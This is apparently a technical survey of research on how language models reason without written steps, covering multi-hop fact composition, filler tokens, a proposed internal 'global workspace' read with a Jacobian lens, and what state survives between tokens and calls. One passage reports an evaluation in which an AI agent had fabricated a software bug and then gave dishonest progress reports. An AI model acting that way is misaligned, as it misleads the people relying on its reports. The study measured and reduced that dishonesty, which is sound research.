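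Since the training data were the same, the improvement at 8B is probably an effect of size. The 8B transformers are both deeper and wider than the 3B ones, with 32 layers instead of 26 and a width of 4,096 instead of 3,072, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The smaller models probably didn't fail for lack of layers, though. In earlier experiments with synthetic data, Allen-Zhu found that a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on a multi-hop lookup task. That model had an added component that mixes neighbouring tokens, but so did some of the transformers in the larger study. It was also trained on many examples of the skill, whereas the web text apparently contained too few for models eighty times its size.

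### What the training text has to contain

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of examples using invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with one friend and one enemy. The training text included all the biographies, but only one group of people also appeared in statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

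After fine-tuning on two-hop questions about some members of the first group, GPT-2 small answered up to 76 percent of two-hop questions about other members of that group. It never answered more than 2 percent of two-hop questions about the second group, although one baseline model answered 97 percent of one-hop questions about them. Three-hop accuracy was at most 2 percent for either group. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters left two-hop accuracy for the second group at 1 percent.

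The wording of the added statements also mattered. Statements that left out the friend's name raised two-hop accuracy to 54 percent when written in ordinary language and to 71 percent when written as structured data. Statements that included the name had no effect by themselves. Memorising the combined facts would produce the same pattern, and Karmim and colleagues conclude that training created associations for particular people rather than a reusable method of combining facts.

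They also argue that no number of parameters can make up for missing exposure. Their largest model is far too small to establish this, and they acknowledge that ordinary text may provide such exposure by mentioning related facts near each other. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that larger models, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. This is consistent with ordinary text providing the exposure, since the natural fact may have appeared in enough different contexts during pretraining for the model to use it as either step.

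*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), a study of symbolic data, also found that training had to include matching queries. The paper suggests this is one reason knowledge from one-hop tasks doesn't transfer easily to longer chains.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions the longer chains need. Their questions ask for someone such as the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on all the individual facts plus a varying number of questions, and tested it on new questions. Their smaller dataset has 250 people and 10 relations, and their larger one has 500 people and 20 relations. The table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that produced at least 80 percent accuracy. For two hops they tried only one number per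 dataset, so fewer questions might have been enough.

| Hops | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

On the larger dataset, each additional hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. After training on a million four-hop questions, the model got 6.3 percent of new ones right, and after two million it got all of them right. The requirement grew mainly because there were more possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples.

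These models had learned more than a list of answers. On the larger dataset, the number of possible questions grows twentyfold with each hop and reaches 16 million at four hops, so the two million four-hop training questions covered only an eighth of them. Replacing the residual stream at successive layers showed that the model relied on the first person in the chain in its lowest layer and on later people in higher layers. So with enough data, a small transformer learns to follow the chain layer by layer.

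The model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, instead of two million, when it learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones. Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 770 million parameters, still needed large amounts of data. A larger model trained on more text may therefore improve at latent reasoning because of the text rather than its size, and comparisons between commercial models can't separate the two effects.

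### Frontier models that have to answer at once

The largest models do much better than any of these. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from facts the models already know. In one two-hop question, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of seats Colorado has in the US House of Representatives. In a three-hop question, it has to name the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time, and Greenblatt tried to choose facts that rarely occur together.

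| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro had lost the same proportion of its accuracy going from three hops to four as from two to three, it would still have answered about 19 percent correctly, so its accuracy fell more steeply than a fixed failure rate per hop would produce. The longer questions draw on different facts, though, which might explain part of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models weren't always better.

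Google provides no way to switch off written reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted a response as wrong if it included reasoning. He thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes wrote out reasoning that the software didn't show, which would make its scores too high.

These models are better at combining facts in parallel than at chaining them. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two test questions. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80 percent of the time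 at best, and Opus 4.5 never did. Across a larger set of similar questions, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 85.7 to 7.3 percent when it had to convert the sum into an element.

Models have also improved at mathematics without written steps. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. He stated each problem either once or ten times before the model had to answer.

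| Model | Stated once | Stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, then gained almost 10 points with GPT-5.2, which was also the first of them to benefit clearly from repetition. Extra layers probably don't explain gains of this kind, since OpenAI says even its current frontier models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4. The differences between generations could come from width, data or training methods, but the developers haven't published enough to tell.

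On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 answered 45 percent correctly when the prompt contained the problem once and 51 percent when the prompt repeated it five times. With five repeats, it solved about half of the problems that would take three to four minutes for a student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American contest. Greenblatt estimates that the length of the problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning has doubled about every nine months. The solution times are rough estimates generated by Opus 4.5, so the trend is more informative than the times themselves. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

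### What a row of dots can do

Repeating the question can help a model that can't write down its reasoning, and so can adding filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. In Greenblatt's test, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop ones. These gains are surprising because filler contains no information about the problem, and extra tokens in the prompt don't add sequential steps to the forward pass.

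*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler helped both models on several tasks. The largest gain was on small systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 improved from 31 to 61 percent. When the model had to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 percent. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

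In the addition task, the logit lens recovered the first number at the earliest filler dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. Without filler, the two numbers were only weakly readable and not clearly separated.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answer depended on these positions. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different remembered facts, and moved the KV cache entries for 100 dots from the first question to the second. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in its ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The dots therefore carry some of the information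 the model uses to answer, but evidently not all of it.

With filler, the intermediate results in the systems of equations appeared in the same order of layers as without it, but spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each result appeared just before the token that stated it. Filler seems to leave the model's ordinary computation unchanged but let it hold different intermediate results at different positions. This makes better use of the existing layers but does not get around the limit on serial steps.

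The ability to use filler seems to come with more capable models. Earlier research had found no benefit, and Greenblatt found the first measurable one in Claude Opus 3. But the benefit depends on the task. DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly with filler or repetition on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, but its accuracy nearly doubled on Brauer and colleagues' equations, so a model that fails to benefit on one test may still have the ability.

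### Reasoning or recognising the answer

A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't prove that the model followed the chain. A question that ends by asking for a continent, for instance, has only a few possible answers, and other words in the question may be enough to pick one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for signs of this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using only MQuAKE questions with two to four hops that the models answered correctly.

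If a model follows the chain, the bridge entities should become readable in lower layers than the answer. They did in two-hop questions, where Llama 3 8B's bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the person or thing the question starts from, and its answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. In four-hop questions the order reversed, and the answer became readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Patchscopes can be noisy in such low layers, but filtering out doubtful readings did not remove the reversal.

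Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many likely answers at once, partly from the words at the end of the question, and that attention in higher layers then selects among them. Their interventions suggest that this early recall influences the answer more in the weaker model and on questions with more hops. Early recall might explain why Csordás and colleagues found no increase in depth with the number of hops on the same dataset, since a model that recognises the answer needs no extra layers for a longer chain. But the study covers only two models of similar size, so it can't show whether scaling makes such shortcuts more or less common.

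Shortcuts are a less convincing explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's 60 percent, because Greenblatt designed his questions to be hard to guess. But when he used facts he considered better known, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. The number of hops was the same, so at least for Opus 4, much of the difficulty must come from recalling the particular facts.

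He also gave Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt that listed the possible answers for each hop, so it didn't need to recall them. When the problem and tables were repeated, it answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop ones. Matching an entry in a table may take fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights, so the two tasks aren't strictly comparable. Still, Opus 4.5 evidently has enough layers for four dependent lookups. When it fails an ordinary two-hop question, it's probably because the second fact isn't available in the layers where it would be used.

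## Has training given language models an internal workspace?

To combine two facts in one pass, a model has to put its first answer into a form that the layers holding the second fact can use. A shared format would make this easier, because one component could write a result once and many later components could read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models developed something close to this during training. It is the strongest reported case of a transformer acquiring an internal organisation that its architecture doesn't dictate.

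Gurnee and colleagues compare it with the global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people can describe and reason about only a small part of what their brains are doing. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for speech and deliberate reasoning, when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts it to the processors. The researchers take no position on whether models experience anything.

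### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which works badly in early layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, therefore translates the stream before the output step, using the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the last layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The fraction is a Jacobian that spans all the layers from l to the last. The average runs over positions and 1,000 text samples, so it keeps what a direction does in general and drops much of what it does in one particular text. The readout is then

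lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h))

where W is the model's output matrix. If J(l) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The same matrices give every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. This is the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It is therefore a way of sorting the contents of the residual stream, not a separate part of the network.

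Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 first ranks top in the lens's readout about 71 percent of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers.

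Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the next-token prediction. Opus 4.5 seems to use its upper half to carry out steps that depend on earlier results, at least in this kind of calculation. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order of the steps by replacing activations at different depths.

### Swapping one concept for another

A concept could appear in the readout without the model using it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along "spider" and along "ant", then swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 then answered "6", the number of legs an ant has. Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70 percent of the time.

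The model does seem to compute the answer from the intermediate concept. Swapping the directions for intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the directions for the answers, such as "8". If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both swaps would be expected to take effect at about the same depth.

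The researchers also built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a J-space part, which held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. When they prevented the remainder from putting the concept back into the J-space at later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent.

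The result that best fits a workspace comes from an experiment on eight short passages that never name their own language. For a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Sonnet 4.5 answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space readout about as often in every task, so the concept was present each time, but only the naming and reasoning tasks depended on it.

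In other cases the concept enters the J-space only when a task requires it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue fixed-width text, breaking each line at about the right place, without any numbers appearing in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and replacing numbers in the forties with those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

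If the J-space broadcasts its contents, one swap should work for any question about a concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, gives an example in which swapping France for China changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps were less reliable overall, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

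### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to produce next, so that the removal would impair its reasoning but not its ability to say the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to near zero, while most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed far less.

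Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly its full score on multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets, it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Anthropic goes further, writing that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", a broad conclusion to draw from fourteen tasks. Performance held up mostly on tasks that let the model choose among given options or copy from the prompt, and fell mostly on tasks that required new wording. The tasks with lower performance included TriviaQA, whose trivia questions often need only one fact. Since the ablation removes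 directions tied to words, trouble finding the right word could explain part of the pattern, but not the Spanish experiment, in which the model wrote new text without difficulty.

### A few dozen directions in the middle layers

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the residual stream, and typically about 25 of its directions were active at once. It may hold fewer separate items than that. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, the readout at any point included only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

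Lists of related words gave a different result. A few words into a list of 80 from one category, nearly all 80 were in the readout, including those the model hadn't read yet. The J-space evidently represented the category through the words that belong to it. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared from the readout almost at once.

The lens produces readable content from about 38 percent to about 92 percent of the way through the layers, after which its readout shifts to the next token. In the early layers it produces mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

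One experiment that doesn't depend on the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries and used the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a threshold proportion. Global workspace theory predicts a similar all-or-nothing transition in the brain, which neuroscientists call ignition.

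There is also some evidence of broadcasting. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copied J-space content between positions. Disabling the top 1 percent of these heads reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 could report a concept researchers had injected into the prompt, from 54 percent of the time to 9 percent. Disabling them changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions in ordinary text.

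Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this broadcast takes place within one feedforward pass, as content moves to higher layers and later positions, whereas the brain broadcasts through recurrent loops. They also found no clearly separate specialised processors, and claim that the J-space shares many of a global workspace's functions but only some of its architecture.

### What post-training adds

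The J-space is already present in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, mainly changes what the J-space contains. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still processing this message, its readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's readout at the same word contained "pain", "now" and "feels". In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy appeared earlier in the post-trained model than in the base model, although both models then wrote similar replies.

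The post-trained model's J-space also contains reactions to its own output. When Gurnee and colleagues started the model's answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model still argued for that option in 88 percent of cases. When they told it not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent in the base model. They suggest that the model may be monitoring its own processing, but they haven't shown that these words appear because the model failed to suppress the thought, rather than because of the instruction itself.

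Further training can be used to change the J-space. The researchers fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an AI agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readout, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so scaling did not cause this reorganisation.

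### Would the lens find a workspace anywhere?

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how the averaging in the J-lens favours directions whose effects are consistent across texts. Suppose a small push along one direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens misses this direction. If another direction raises the logit by only 0.3, but in every text, the lens picks it up.

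They prove that the strength with which the lens registers a direction v is a product of three factors:

|J · v| = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v)

The factor a is the average size of the direction's effect on the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions (ρτ) and across texts (ρc). In the example, the first direction has a = 1 and ρc = 0, and the second has a = 0.3 and ρc = 1.

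Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens favours such coherent directions in four open language models. They also trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, which differed in how long they tended to persist. The lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicts. Calling anything in such a small network a workspace would be a stretch, so finding coherent directions is not enough to show that a model has one.

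Several of the reported properties may follow from this selection. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction chosen by the lens can account for any share of the variance, so a small share is not evidence of limited capacity. When Claude is told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appears in the readout, but this may be because the lens tends to pick out signals that stay constant over many tokens, as this instruction does. Strong amplification by the MLPs is also less surprising if the lens selects directions whose effects grow from layer to layer.

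Coherence doesn't explain why the same swap changes which author a model names but not the language in which it continues a passage. It also doesn't explain the abrupt switch between two blended countries, because that measurement doesn't use the lens. The theory therefore weakens the argument from variance and amplification more than the argument from interventions. Ostrow and colleagues remain neutral on whether the J-space is a global workspace.

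### What size has to do with it

Gurnee and colleagues write that they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a smaller or less reliable one, or none. Their comparisons between Claude models offer a few hints. Swaps on two-hop questions succeeded 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When models were told to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept tended to appear in the readout more often in larger models. However, Anthropic doesn't publish these models' sizes, and their training may also differ.

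Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 open base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every pair of J-lens directions for 1,456 words. They then compared the resulting tables between models from different families, using a score that is 1 for tables with the same pattern and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The output matrices alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the layers before the output matrix, but training those layers adds to it.

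In late layers, the score rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.09. Most of this growth occurred below roughly 1 billion parameters, and the score then levelled off. The shared geometry also makes it possible to transfer directions between models. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer directions for 300 other words. Pushing the second model along a transferred direction changed its predictions for other words in much the same pattern as pushing it along its own corresponding direction.

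This is evidence that language models above a fairly modest size arrange the effects of words in similar ways, but not that larger models are more likely to have a workspace. Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" for the geometry of all the J-lens directions, and in that sense even image classifiers that have never processed text have a J-space. Murphy and Brostow didn't test whether models need this J-space to reason but not to write fluent text.

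The exploratory measurements on open models in Elie's *J-space, open models* are more tentative. An AI agent ran them almost autonomously, and Elie warns that the experimental design may not make sense to an expert. In Qwen3 1.7B, the J-lens directions divided the layers into an early block, a long middle block and a short late block, much as they do in Claude, so this structure doesn't seem to require a very large model. However, in two models measured on long texts, a small push's effect on later tokens faded more slowly in early layers than in middle ones. We would expect the opposite if the middle layers were specialised for holding content over time.

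Ostrow and colleagues noticed that coherence fell more steeply from one J-lens direction to the next in Qwen3 14B than in the smaller models they examined, as if the larger model concentrated its coherent effects in fewer directions. They did not test how this changes with size. The selective swap and ablation experiments, which bear most directly on whether there is a workspace, still come from Claude models, and none compares a series of models that differ only in the number of parameters.

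## What state survives from one token, turn or call to the next?

A workspace that forms during a forward pass can help with later tokens only if its contents outlast the pass. When the pass ends, the software discards the residual stream but keeps the new token and the keys and values that each layer computed. After the reply, it may discard the keys and values too. What survives therefore depends on both the model and the software that runs it.

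### From one token to the next

The KV cache carries intermediate results that later tokens use, as Brauer and colleagues' experiment with filler dots showed. But results from a deep layer never reach a shallower one through the cache, and the software never revises an entry. If a model takes "bank" to mean a river bank and the next sentence shows it was a financial one, the entries for "bank" stay the same, and only the entries for later tokens can reflect the correction.

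The cache also contains no information beyond what the text and the weights determine. The first layer computes its keys and values from the embeddings of the tokens in the text, and each later layer computes its own from the previous layer's output. Randomness enters only when the sampling program draws a token, which then becomes part of the text.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared text generation with and without a cache in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways when the most probable token was always chosen. In layers with full attention, the rebuilt keys and values matched the stored ones to the last bit, as long as the computer did the arithmetic in the same order. Computers round after each operation, so a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally which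 token the model produces if two are almost equally probable.

Losing the cache therefore slows generation but, apart from rounding, destroys no information. To write 1,000 tokens from a nearly empty prompt, a model with a cache processes about 1,000 positions. Without one, it reprocesses the whole text for every new token, a total of 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 positions.

### Is the cache a running state?

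Someone could object that the cache is a state in the full sense, because each new version depends only on the previous version and the newest token, as in the state-tracking rule. A program could delete the text, keep the cache and continue the conversation. Being able to rebuild the cache doesn't count against this view, because replaying the inputs to an ordinary recurrent network also rebuilds its internal state.

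The objection is right about the definition, but the two kinds of state differ in how much sequential computation they can contain. A recurrent network keeps transforming its state, so rebuilding that state after 100,000 tokens generally takes 100,000 updates in a row. A transformer adds new entries to its cache, and the depth limit on a forward pass applies to each entry, so a model with 80 layers can rebuild its cache for the same text in 80 sequential rounds.

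### How much the store grows with scale

The size of the cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A KV head is a set of keys and values that several attention heads may share. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the formula gives:

| Model | Layers | KV heads | Head size | Cache per token |
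|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 4 | 256 | 136 KiB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 128 KiB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8 | 128 | 320 KiB |

For a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 16 GiB in the 8B Llama model and 40 GiB in the 70B one. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters but only 2.5 times the cache, and the whole increase comes from its additional layers. Each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token in both models, although the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger.

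Gemma 3 4B has a larger key-value cache per token than Llama 3.1 8B, despite having half the parameters. In practice it needs less memory on long texts, because 29 of its 34 layers attend only to recent tokens and the software can drop their older entries. Cache size therefore depends on design choices that are only loosely related to parameter count.

A larger cache doesn't hold more information about what the user wrote. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The cache uses 1,048,576 bits per token in the 8B model and 2,621,440 in the 70B model. The additional bits record what the layers computed from the text. A larger model may well compute more useful things, but it stores them in the same kind of cache.

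### From one turn or call to the next

Each reply in a chat is usually a separate inference call, although the chat seems continuous to the user. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so the developer's program sends the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI can also store the messages and assemble the prompt itself, but it still bills the developer for all the earlier tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same arrangement for Claude and likens the context window, which holds up to a million tokens in newer models, to a "working memory".

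Reprocessing a long conversation for each reply takes a lot of computation, so developers offer prompt caching. OpenAI stores the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price, and usually charges a tenth of the normal rate for tokens it finds there. Activations can therefore survive between calls, but the software reuses them only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. If it finds no match, the model processes the text again and arrives at the same state, apart from rounding. Two conversations that begin with the same instructions can also share one stored entry.

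On older Claude models, Anthropic removes earlier written reasoning from the conversation when the user sends a new message. Anthropic keeps it by default for Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards. It gives developers the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their programs send back with each exchange. OpenAI uses encrypted reasoning items in much the same way. The user can't read the reasoning carried forward this way, but it is still a sequence of tokens.

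### Can a model keep a choice it never wrote down?

In principle, the cache could hold an unspoken choice. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the model replies that it has one. While processing those words, its layers could encode 7 in the keys and values, and the model could use it in later answers. If the cache were lost, recomputing it from the same text with the same weights would produce 7 again. Whether models do this depends on training, so size could make a difference.

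Many tests of working memory don't address this question because they put everything the model needs in the prompt. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, adapts a clinical test in which people search boxes for hidden objects and must remember where they have looked. Because language models are stateless, the adapted version includes the earlier moves in the prompt.

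Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot keep a secret consistently. Suppose the model is hosting a game of Hangman, and both "cat" and "car" fit everything it has said so far. The player guesses T. The right reply is yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the model draws its reply from

π(reply | conversation, guess)

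and this distribution is the same in both cases, so the reply can't be right for both words.

The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. This assumption fails for a model that always chooses "cat" after a particular opening, because the text then determines the word, even though a player without access to the weights can't work it out. The word could still vary between games, because the sampling program varies the wording of the model's first reply and the model could tie its choice to that wording. The theorem therefore rules out a secret chosen independently of the text, but not every unspoken commitment. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) makes a similar overstatement when it says that a decision the model hasn't written down leaves no trace in the hardware.

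### Thinking of a number

The architecture permits such commitments, so experiments have to establish whether models make them. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether the number was 1, 2 and so on, putting each question to each model in 200 separate runs. If a model has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, so they almost always said no, whatever the number.

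A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model has made a choice, because a model that says yes to each of ten numbers 10 percent of the time also reaches 1. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, with most of its yes answers at seven. With the randomness in sampling nearly removed, it said yes to seven in about 90 percent of runs, as a model with a fixed default choice would. But any such commitment was fragile, because the sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

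Huang and colleagues also used a mathematical magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, duplicate them, then move, set aside and remove numbers following instructions that never mention their values. The routine guarantees that the last number left equals the one set aside earlier. The table shows how often the model named the same number for both, along with the sums from the first test.

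| Model | Sum of "yes" rates | Successful tricks out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 2 |

Neither test shows a steady trend with size. Written reasoning helped much more, raising Qwen2.5 72B from 2 successes to 37, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded all 150 times. But a model that can write out its reasoning can invent four numbers at the end and then work through the instructions, so success doesn't show that it chose them at the start. A model could also pass without any hidden numbers by guessing that the two answers should match.

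The third experiment was a version of Twenty Questions with up to 250 questions. The model had to think of an object, and the researchers asked how its size, weight, density or hardness compared with those of other objects. They ended the game when none of their 60 objects fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini lasted 41 questions on average and never reached the end in 200 games. GPT-4o lasted 75 on average and reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5 percent of its games.

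A control experiment by Huang and colleagues implies that most of the failures would have occurred even if the model had remembered its choice perfectly, although the researchers blame them mainly on the lack of a persistent hidden choice. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, it finished 21 percent of games but lasted only 68 questions on average. When they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games.

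### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues used a test that depends less on long chains of answers. In one task the model hosted Hangman, and in the other it played a patient with an undisclosed illness for a medical student to diagnose. A program played four turns with the model and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch it asked the model to reveal the secret word or illness. In the others it asked about five candidates, including the revealed one, that fitted everything said so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the candidate it had revealed and reject the other four.

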